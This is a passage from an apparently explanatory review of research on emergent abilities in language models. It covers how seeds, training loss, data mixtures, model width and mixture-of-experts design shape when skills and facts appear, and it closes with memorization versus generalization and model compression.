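Exact match could have created the two clusters by pushing the scores of middling networks towards zero. To check this, the team averaged the loss on the worst token of each answer over the test, a measure with no cut-off. They chose the worst token because errors are rare and an average over all tokens would hide them. The addition networks still fell into two clusters. The counting networks did so less clearly, and the losses of the failed networks varied widely. The clusters therefore do not depend on a cut-off, but the worst token is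 a severe standard, and the addition result would be more convincing if a milder score showed the same gap.

### Do language models behave the same way?

For a more realistic test, Rosie Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained each whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different random replacements per mixture (20 for some of the larger model's mixtures, according to an appendix).

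When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to 0%. At 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or higher. Above 20%, every run scored roughly 25% or more. Raising the share of MMLU questions thus had the same effect as adding parameters had in the toy networks. The larger model needed a smaller share, as all its runs scored around or above 25% with 10% MMLU questions.

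Random guessing on MMLU scores 25%, so a model that scores near zero is failing to answer with a letter at all. The two clusters therefore separate models that relearned the test's format from models that did not, and they show little about knowledge or reasoning. The clusters remain visible in the loss, and a statistical test put the chance of so clear a split arising from a single cluster at less than one in a thousand. But a model that is unlikely to answer with a letter will also give the right letter a low probability, so the loss may reflect the same format failure. The comparison between the two sizes is also uneven, because the larger model was trained for five passes through the data and the smaller for only two. The extra training may account for some of the larger model's reliability.

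The same team found a clearer example by training small networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network that has learned the English rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" One that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules. With three layers, the 80 networks clustered around 70% correct and followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger networks were more consistent even when they were wrong.

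None of this involves repeating the full training of a language model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did that for the Pythia family, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. It found little sign of two clusters. Within each size, average accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds, except for two runs at 410 million parameters whose loss had spiked during training. On several harder benchmarks, no model of any size did better than chance, so those tests could not have revealed a split.

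Yet runs with similar averages often gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between the answers of two runs was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An average over many questions can therefore be stable even when each run gets different questions right.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in single skills, using ten runs of Pythia at each of the same five sizes. In one task, the model saw a series of numbers, then the beginning of the same series again, and had to continue it. Depending on the seed, some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Each task was a single prompt that a model could only get right or wrong, so some of the division between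 success and failure is built into the test. However, the probability of the correct token also stayed very low and then rose sharply within a short stretch of training, which right-or-wrong scoring cannot explain.

This extends the finding to ordinary pre-training, but only for elementary skills in models with less than half a billion parameters. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* reports that the benchmark accuracies of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly across eight seeds, and still varied substantially when only the starting parameters differed. Eight runs are too few to tell whether the results form two clusters or one wide spread, but they show that chance can determine which of two models of this size scores higher when each is trained only once.

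### What each side can still claim

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their conclusion before publication. In the preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they called the choice of score "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added that language models may well have others.

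A score of zero on a short exact-match test is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. The smaller GPT-3 models, for example, have been shown to have some ability at arithmetic. But scoring doesn't explain every jump, because several also appear in scores that have no threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work, also concludes that the choice of score explains only some of the reported cases.

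The idea that smooth scores make new abilities foreseeable has less support. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer says of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming". But his team re-scored abilities that were already known. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that their paper does not explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when. Wei made a similar point about his own data, in which the loss of small models improved steadily but he could not use it to forecast when accuracy would rise. Later methods such as PASSUNTIL, which measures very low success rates more finely, are meant to make such predictions possible.

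The evidence is consistent with some changes being abrupt, at least within a single training run. It is also reasonable to call a large rise in exact match a real change for anyone who uses the model, whatever happened to the loss. But the experiments with many seeds count against the idea that an ability has one critical size, which a chart with a single run per size can locate. In those experiments, a model had to reach a minimum size, and beyond that, size mostly changed the probability that it would acquire the ability. The data mixture changed that probability too. If large models behave the same way, the thresholds that the surveys report are partly due to chance in particular runs. Nobody has tested this at the scale of GPT-3, where the evidence for emergent abilities began.

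## Tracking models through training

Most of the charts so far have one point for each finished model. Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and testing these shows how an ability develops within a single network. With checkpoints from models of several sizes, researchers can test whether an ability depends on the model's size or on its loss. Larger models usually have lower loss, but a small model late in training can have the same loss as a large one early in training. If size matters apart from its effect on loss, the large model should still score higher.

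### Three sizes on one curve

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues made this comparison in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenizer and architecture. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on twelve benchmarks, six in each language. The tasks included general knowledge, reading comprehension, examinations and school mathematics.

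When the team plotted scores against loss, the checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a higher score. Knowing a checkpoint's size as well as its loss would have added almost nothing to a prediction of its score. Training compute predicted scores less well, because on most tasks the three models followed different curves when the team plotted scores against compute.

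Checkpoints from one run are not independent of each other, so the team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. These models largely fell on common curves too. Published results for Pythia and Meta's first Llama models also did, except during the first tenth of the largest Llama's training, when it did worse than smaller models with the same loss.

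Scores on eight of the twelve benchmarks rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, GSM8K and its Chinese translation), all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Du and colleagues suspect that these four tasks are harder. The multiple-choice format does not seem to be the reason, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start.

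They also checked whether marking answers only as right or wrong had created the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score is harder to interpret, since it also improves when probabilities become less extreme. For four options, it adds up the squared error on each one, so a model that always gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 shows progress at the task. The checkpoints' Brier scores improved before the loss reached 2.2, but fell below 0.75 only afterwards.

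Du and colleagues use the same argument against the re-scoring of LaMDA by Schaeffer's team. The published values suggest that Schaeffer's team divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing, and the smaller models improved smoothly but still did worse than guessing.

There is much less evidence for the threshold than for the common curve. None of the 28 smaller models or the Pythia models rose clearly above chance on the four hard benchmarks, and Meta had not published the necessary curves for Llama. The evidence for the threshold therefore comes from only three training runs, one per size. Nobody repeated them with different random seeds to see whether the threshold would move.

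### Emergence defined by loss

Based on these results, Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. They write performance above chance as zero when the loss is above a threshold η, and as rising as the loss falls below η. Since loss depends on both parameters and tokens, the model size needed to reach η depends on the number of training tokens.

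Hoffmann's formula can illustrate how far the size threshold moves with the amount of training data. To reach a loss of 2.2, a model needs about 48 billion parameters if it trains on 50 billion tokens, 9 billion with 100 billion tokens, and only 0.8 billion with 3 trillion. With 20 billion tokens, no model size is enough. These numbers do not apply to Du's own models, because loss values depend on the text and the tokenizer. One of those models, with 6 billion parameters and 250 billion training tokens, stayed near chance although the formula predicts a loss of 2.15. But the formula still helps explain why small models trained on far more text could do tasks that had seemed to require larger models in 2022.

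The new definition has the same weakness that CSET found in the old one. Every model starts training with a high loss and no abilities, so the definition, read literally, covers everything a model learns, including the general knowledge that improved steadily from the start. Only the formula's threshold separates MMLU from TriviaQA. The definition also does not explain why the threshold is 2.2 or why four rather different tests share it.

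### The same loss from different data

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which features of training change the relation between loss and performance. They trained models from scratch, changed one feature at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Including published models, they had more than 6,000 checkpoints. Model size, context length (how much text a model can take in at once) and optimizer settings made almost no difference. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different design, made little difference. Changing the training text, however, moved the whole curve.

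Two of the Llama models, each with 417 million parameters, show how much training data can matter. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on C4, a more general collection. Both had an average loss of 3.58 on five collections of text, but on the correct answers to MMLU questions the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33. The C4 model was slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense. A Mamba model trained on C4 had almost the same average loss on benchmark answers as the C4 Llama model (4.75 against 4.78).

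Lourie and colleagues rely on this study as evidence when they use loss as a guide to ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adds support, since its runs all fell on one curve even though they differed in scale and in how the researchers expanded the training data.

Neither study tests Du's threshold, though. Mayilvahanan's team measured the loss on correct answers instead of accuracy, and the 2026 study did the same for hard tasks such as GSM8K. This loss can fall smoothly while a model gets no better at choosing between answers. On one set of science questions, a Mamba model never did better than chance, but its loss followed the predicted curve throughout.

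*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) shows what can go wrong when models learning a new language are trained on different data. The researchers took models trained mostly on English and continued pre-training one version of each on Basque alone and another on Basque mixed with 20% English. They measured perplexity on Basque text and accuracy on both Basque multiple-choice questions and a test of in-context learning that contains no words. In one of the test's tasks, the model is given lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and has to infer that it should pick the largest number.

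| Starting model | Continued training | Basque perplexity | Basque questions | In-context learning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Basque and English | 1.73 | 55.8% | 42.0% |
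| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Basque only | 1.82 | 54.8% | 41.2% |

The 13-billion-parameter pair is the clearest case. The version trained only on Basque predicts Basque text slightly better than the version with English, but scores 7 points lower on questions in Basque. It had lost much of its in-context learning ability, and most of the questions came with five solved examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on Basque, this ability fell almost to zero within the first few steps and only partly recovered. The version with English gained 8 points on the Basque questions between steps 2,000 and 4,000, which would look like emergence on a chart, while the Basque-only version had no similar rise.

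Elhady and colleagues traced the damage to the sudden change of language. The 7-billion-parameter model's parameters moved further in the first 10 steps of training without English than in the whole of training with it. To test this explanation, the team included English in only the first tenth of training. That was enough to bring the model's score on the Basque questions to 35.1% and preserve its in-context learning. Llama 3.1, however, lost very little without English.

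The loss on one kind of text may therefore not reflect an ability that depends on another kind. This does not contradict Du's finding, which concerns models trained on the same text. The loss on the answers to the few-shot questions did separate the two versions within the first few steps, long before accuracy did.

### Equal loss and equal data, but different skills

Keeping the data fixed is not always enough either. Many leading models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Adding experts increases the number of parameters but hardly changes the computation per token.

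Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained many mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer. Models with more experts always had a lower pre-training loss. As this loss fell, scores on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, improved, but GSM8K scores improved only up to a point and then got worse. The loss on the correct GSM8K solutions began to rise at about the same point, so exact-match marking does not explain the decline. Among models with the same pre-training loss, those that sent each token through more experts did better at mathematics.

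The team then trained the models further on GSM8K problems with reinforcement learning. Separately, they had each model answer every question 128 times and used the most common answer. Both methods raised the scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer.

A model can lower its average loss by storing more facts or by reasoning better, and adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model seems to help mainly with facts. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Mixture of Parrots* that adding experts kept improving memorization while reasoning levelled off. Mayilvahanan's team would not have seen this, because they included no mixture-of-experts models in their comparison of designs. They also used no dedicated test of school mathematics, such as GSM8K.

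Ordinary models show smaller discrepancies between loss and task performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly during training. Models with lower loss usually did better on tasks, but some models with similar losses performed differently, and in a few comparisons the model with the higher loss did better. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two designs for very deep networks.

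### The order in which skills appear

A single loss value also doesn't show which skills a model has learned. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ten published models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks throughout training. The 53 simple tasks included turning "run" into "running" and translating a word. The 38 composite tasks chained such steps, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model and task, the team recorded the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed level, usually 80%.

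The models learned the tasks in much the same order. They learned copying early, followed by changes of case, word forms and translation, in that order, with harder tasks such as multi-step arithmetic near the end. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.87 even between Amber, trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal, trained mainly on code.

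Part of this agreement may come from tasks that were too hard for every model. The team tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, which raises the correlation without showing anything about the order of learning. The agreement also fell substantially when the team timed each task by when the model reached a fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed level.

The team expected composite tasks to appear no earlier than their parts, and 54 of 76 did. Another 19 appeared before one of their parts, and 3 before both. Arithmetic partly explains this order. A model that gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets both right only 64% of the time, so it will usually pass 80% on the parts first. The 22 exceptions are therefore more surprising than the 54 tasks that appeared in the expected order. All three composites that appeared before both of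 their parts involved finding the first letter of a word, so that task may have been harder on its own than its designers assumed.

Each model in this study was trained only once, with checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart, so tasks learned close together could easily appear in a different order in another run. Baherwani and colleagues, by contrast, timed each skill separately in ten runs per model size. The shared order still gives reason to doubt that skills appear at random. It also suggests that changing the training data affects when a skill appears more than its place in the order.

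### Gains after the loss has levelled off

If loss determined ability, no ability would improve while the loss stayed flat. Small networks can be exceptions because of grokking, or delayed generalization. A network trained repeatedly on the same sums first gets all of those right, and only much later starts to get new sums right. Language models see most of their training text only once, so it is less clear that they can do this.

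In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They selected training passages on which the loss had become low and stable, sorted them by when this happened, and matched them with benchmark questions on similar subjects. Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages the model took longer to learn.

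But some of this pattern comes from how the passages and questions were chosen. The passages were included because their loss had stopped falling, and the analysis focuses on questions that the model eventually answered correctly and consistently. The model was still learning from other text, which could have taught it the answers even while its loss on these passages stayed flat.

Li, Fan and Zhou also found that accuracy followed changes in the model's routing (which experts it used for which text) much more closely than it followed the loss. As accuracy rose, passages shared more of the same experts, with correlations of 0.93 or stronger in all four subject areas. These correlations come from fewer than ten checkpoints, because the team left out those from before accuracy began to rise steadily.

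Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li's team fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it, so the gains may not come from pre-training alone. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one. They separated sentence pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase had not. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones.

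The team compared each delay with the delays from 1,000 random divisions of the same pairs to rule out chance. This comparison does not rule out another explanation, which is that phrases found in the training text may be made of more common words, which a model would learn sooner anyway. The team also dropped a sixth rule because it showed no delay. The experiment covers only the first 2,000 steps of training, so it shows that models can handle familiar cases before new ones, but not that they keep improving after their overall loss has stopped falling.

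### Cause, summary or correlate

Developers cannot set a model's loss directly. They can change the text, the number of parameters or the length of training, which changes what the network computes and therefore both its loss and its benchmark scores. Loss does not cause ability in the way that data or size can. A change can therefore improve the loss while harming a model's abilities, as in Nakamura's experiment, where adding experts lowered the loss but eventually made the models worse at mathematics.

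For ordinary models trained on the same text, loss is a good measure of how far learning has progressed, and a better one than size or compute. On this evidence, a larger model has no special advantage over a smaller one that has reached the same loss. Size still matters because a low loss is easier for a larger model to reach, and a small model may never reach it. When the training text changes, loss only correlates with ability, and the gap in ability between two models with the same loss can be larger than the gap between one model size and the next.

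## Controlled experiments on model size and data

A small model trained for long enough can match the loss of a larger one trained on less text, but it is less clear whether this is always possible. Comparisons of published models cannot settle the question because developers usually change the data along with the size. Some researchers have therefore trained models that vary only in size or only in data, and their experiments are the best evidence of how extra parameters help.

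### When more text is not enough

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, distinguish two kinds of advantage a larger model can have. They call an improvement "learnable via data scaling" if the small model could catch up by training on more text, and "learnable via model scaling" if the small model would stay behind even with unlimited text. The larger model trains on a limited amount of text, set by the compute optimum, which is the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for its compute.

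Hoffmann's formula implies a size ratio at which the small model can no longer catch up. With compute fixed, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the parameter term by about α% of its value, and the lost tokens raise the data term by about β% of its value. At the best split, these two effects cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The data term is therefore α/β times the parameter term, and the reducible loss (everything above the floor E) is

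A/N^α + B/D^β = (1 + α/β) × A/N^α

A small model with unlimited text has no data term, so its reducible loss is just A/N^α for its own, smaller N. The larger model wins if its size exceeds the small model's by a factor of more than

(1 + α/β)^(1/α)

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 2.21^2.94, or about 10.

A model with 1 billion parameters can never get below a loss of 2.04. A compute-optimal model with 3 billion parameters reaches 2.23 after about 170 billion tokens, and the 1-billion-parameter model could reach the same loss with about 890 billion. A compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters reaches 1.94, which the 1-billion-parameter model cannot match with any amount of text.

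The factor of ten depends on the accuracy of the formula. It is about seven if both exponents are 0.353, as in the refit by Muennighoff and colleagues. Hoffmann's team also fitted the formula to runs that used at most 500 billion tokens, so the fit does not test whether the formula holds as data grows without limit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that power laws may fail in that limit. Their version of the argument uses exponents of 0.46 and 0.51, which do not match the fitted loss formula and look more like the exponents for how the best N and D grow with compute. They also reason that loss falls faster with model size when data is unlimited than at the compute optimum, but in Hoffmann's formula it falls at the same rate in both cases. Their conclusion still follows, because a large enough model can make up for the loss added by its finite data.

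### Why rare tasks need wide networks

A difference in loss does not show which tasks the larger model has learned, so Huang's team studied this question in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. A network learns several tasks at once, each of which requires predicting some numbers from a long list of random inputs. The tasks share one layer of N units, where N is the network's width. Each task depends on a number of features, and the network can keep only N features in total.

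The team proved that the best network of a given width keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

utility = how often the task occurs × how important the feature is to that task

Suppose that one task makes up 95% of the training examples and another 5%, and that in both tasks the importance of the j-th feature is 1/j². The ranking is then:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, feature 1 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.950 |
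| 2 | Common task, feature 2 | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, feature 3 | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, feature 4 | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, feature 1 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, feature 5 | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

A network of width four learns nothing about the rare task, and a network of width five learns its main feature. The rare task's second feature ranks tenth, so learning it requires a width of ten. The rare task is no harder than the common one, and a network with a single unit could learn the rare task's main feature if it trained on that task alone. The narrow network can represent the solution but fails to learn it because of what else is in the training data.

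Changing the data can therefore have the same effect as adding units. If the rare task's share rises from 5% to 12%, its main feature moves up to third place and a width of three is enough, and at 25% the feature is in second place. But a network of width four that represents the rare task's main feature has to drop the common task's fourth feature.

The team checked the rule by training networks of different widths on 32 tasks, some of them very rare. The loss on each task closely matched the prediction, and only wide networks learned the rarest tasks. Training for up to ten times as long did not help the narrow ones. When the tasks also differed in complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did. A network can learn a rarer task that depends on few features before a common one that depends on many.

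### Learning and forgetting

The ranking describes the best possible network but doesn't explain how training reaches it. Even a wide network has difficulty learning a rare task, because it sees few examples of it. Huang and colleagues attribute the wide network's success to reduced interference, meaning that updates for one task are less likely to undo those for another.

Their simplest case has one unit and two tasks. Each example of the rare task turns the unit slightly towards that task, and each example of the common task turns it back. If η is the size of each update, the share of the rare-task learning that survives G updates on the common task is about

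(1 − 2η)^G

With η = 0.01, about 82% of the unit's progress on the rare task remains after 10 common-task updates, but only 13% remains after 100. If the next rare example comes after 100 updates, the unit starts almost from the beginning. The team calls this an update-and-forget loop.

More width breaks the loop because training on a task changes the network only to the extent that the network still makes errors on that task. A wide network soon handles the common tasks almost perfectly, so their updates become small and barely change the rare task's features. The network then retains what it learned from one rare example until it sees the next. A narrow network has too few units to finish learning the common tasks, so their updates stay large.

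To separate forgetting from a lack of examples, the team withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, keeping the total number of examples the same. After each batch, narrow networks learned some of the task and then forgot it, while wide networks retained most of it and improved with the next batch. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones far more.

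### The same test in language models

These networks are much simpler than a language model, so the team repeated the experiment with OLMo, an open family of language models. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They also inserted two artificial tasks that were unlikely to appear anywhere else in the training data.

Both tasks use 100 arbitrary words, each standing for a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a third word shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means "true". In the modular addition task, the third word stands for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible word pairs, half of which the team kept for testing. A model can memorize the training pairs, but to answer the others it has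 to learn which number each word stands for, or at least the words' numerical order.

The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At the low end, a full run of 50,000 batches includes only about 5,000 examples. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones and did better on the unseen pairs. On modular addition, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies went from memorizing the training pairs to solving new ones. Each model learned the more frequent tasks first. Models learned less when the same number of examples was bunched together, with 100 in every hundredth batch instead of one in every batch.

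The team also looked for interference directly by measuring how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the 20-million-parameter model, the alignment averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the parameters that the task needed. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was practically zero. Some of this difference is expected, because random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, but that is also a plausible reason why width reduces interference.

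This is better evidence about size than any comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The text was the same for every model, and the frequency of each task was known. A shortage of text cannot explain why the smallest model failed, since it had up to 30,000 tokens per parameter. The models with 20 million parameters or more also had the same number of layers and differed mainly in width.

All five models used the same learning rate, which is a weakness. Lourie and colleagues found that few settings work well for small models, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The experiment also stops at 4 billion parameters and covers only two very short tasks. Huang and colleagues call their results supporting evidence and do not claim that interference accounts for all the benefits of scale.

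They suggest that making a task more frequent in the training data may be a cheaper way to teach it than making the model larger. That works if the developer knows in advance which task to teach, whereas a larger model picks up rare tasks that the developer didn't single out.

### Facts that a model learns all at once

Huang's rule ranks features one by one, so a model should pick up new skills one by one as it grows. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a case in which a model learns a large amount of knowledge almost at once. They invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with educational web pages. They tested whether a model could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

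In one experiment, models with 14 to 410 million parameters were trained on 32 billion tokens of data mixtures that included 320,000 biographies. For each mixture, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose quickly to above 60%. When biographies made up a larger share of the mixture, smaller models could learn them.

The share of biographies in the training text also had a threshold. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and they improved steadily once the share passed 30%. In a harder version with 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million parameters scored near zero when the share was 30% and scored 80% when it was 40%. The team tested no share in between, so this rise may be less sudden than it looks. They saw similar thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

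Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the team trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, showing it each biography about 3,000 times, but it still scored near zero. The 410-million-parameter model also failed at that share after about 200 exposures to each biography. It reached 80% at the higher share, which shows that it had the capacity to store most of the biographies but used it for something else at the lower share.

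Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack of limited size with the most valuable goods. Each bit of a model's storage can hold biographies or patterns in the web text, and training puts it to whichever use lowers the overall loss more. Each bit used for biographies lowers the loss by the same amount, which depends on how often each fact appears. Each further bit used for web text lowers the loss by less, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. A small model therefore uses all its storage for web text. Once a model is large enough that another bit would lower the loss more if used for biographies, all its further storage goes to biographies until it has stored them all.

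The jump is steep because every biography is equally common and therefore becomes worth learning at the same model size. Facts in real text vary widely in frequency, so a growing model would cross their thresholds at different sizes, and its total knowledge could rise smoothly. Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be less visible in mixed material such as Wikipedia. They found a similar threshold for a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line through two points, but again all the examples had the same form and frequency.

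The theory also predicts how rare a fact can be before a model ignores it. If the loss on web text follows a power law in model size M with exponent α, then

threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

The team measured α as 0.283 for their web text, so the exponent should be 1.283, and a model ten times larger should learn facts 19 times rarer. To test this, they divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with very different frequencies and found the rarest group that each model could learn. The measured exponent was 1.152, or facts 14 times rarer for a model ten times larger. The prediction is roughly right, but over a thousandfold increase in size, the rarities given by the two exponents would differ by a factor of about 2.5.

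Published models show a similar pattern. Gu and colleagues tested Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models on questions about people and things in Wikipedia, using page views to estimate how often each fact appears in training text. In each family, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity threshold fell roughly as a power law as model size increased. Page views are an indirect measure and each family has only a few sizes, so the results support the general trend more than the exact formula.

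If learning depends on how often each fact appears, a model might learn more from fewer facts. The team tested this on the 410-million-parameter model, which had learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. When they kept a random quarter of the biographies and repeated those more often, accuracy rose to 24%. Keeping 56% raised it to 40%, but at 62.5% it fell back to near zero because each biography was again too rare. On real Wikipedia biographies, keeping half quadrupled the number of facts learned. Adding versions that gave the name, birth date and occupation in one short line raised the number about twentyfold.

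These thresholds also make small experiments a risky guide to large models. Developers often test a data mixture on a small model first. If that model is below the threshold for some source of knowledge, the source will look useless, even though a larger model might learn a great deal from it.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

The knapsack comparison assumes that a model's storage is limited. The usual estimates of this limit come from experiments in which the model has nothing to learn except the information it is meant to store. The estimates vary with the kind of information and how often it is repeated.

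*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that the models in *Physics of Language Models* reached the estimated 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. With 100 repetitions, they stored only half as much. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the test of Morris and colleagues, using random labels instead of random strings of tokens. In 96 runs on small transformers, storage again grew in proportion to model size, but at a much lower rate.

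| What the model had to store | Experiment | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings of tokens | Morris and colleagues | 3.6 |
| Artificial facts, 1,000 repetitions | *Physics of Language Models* | 2 |
| Artificial facts, 100 repetitions | *Physics of Language Models* | 1 |
| Random labels | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 |

The 0.78 figure is lower partly because the researchers did not search for the point in training when each model stored the most. All four figures describe what training achieved under particular conditions, not fixed properties of transformers.

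It is harder to convert bits into an amount of real knowledge. At an estimated 2 bits per parameter, 7 billion parameters could hold the English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites another group's estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two collections differ, but a gap of more than a hundredfold shows how uncertain such conversions are.

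A model's storage limit is also a poor guide to what it will store. In *Physics of Language Models*, putting the name of the source, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each training text significantly increased the amount of knowledge that models stored, with no change in the number of parameters. The models learned which sources were rich in facts and prioritized them.

### Recall and generalization

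More storage capacity should help most with questions whose answers are in the training text. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang et al., 2024) tested whether larger models rely on memory to the same degree in every kind of task. The study used the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They all trained on the same public text, which made them well suited to isolating the effect of size and let the team search that text.

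For each task, they collected pairs of phrases that belong together, such as a phrase from a question and one from its answer, and counted how often each pair occurred in the training text. They then calculated the rank correlation between these counts and the probabilities the model gave to its answers. A high correlation means the model's answers follow the frequencies in its training text. They call this distributional memorization, and it does not require the model to repeat any passage word for word.

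According to Berti and colleagues' summary of the results, the correlation on TriviaQA rose with model size and exceeded 0.35 in the largest model. On translation, school mathematics and the parts of MMLU that require reasoning, it fell as models grew. Larger models' translations also contained more word combinations that were absent from the training text. A separate analysis of which training documents most influenced the answers gave consistent results. Documents containing the matching phrase pairs had a large influence on TriviaQA and almost none on translation.

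Extra parameters thus seem to improve recall by letting the model store more of its training text, and translation by making the model less dependent on that text. The result for mathematics is weaker because the team counts any departure from the training frequencies as generalization, even if the answer is wrong, and Du and colleagues had found that Pythia models never rose clearly above chance on GSM8K. The falling correlation on that task shows that larger models copied less, but it does not show that they reasoned better.

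### Shrinking a large model

If a model needs extra parameters mainly to learn rare things during training, a developer might be able to remove many of them afterwards. Three common methods reduce a model's size in memory. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits than the usual 16, pruning removes parameters, and low-rank decomposition replaces a large table of parameters with the product of two smaller ones.

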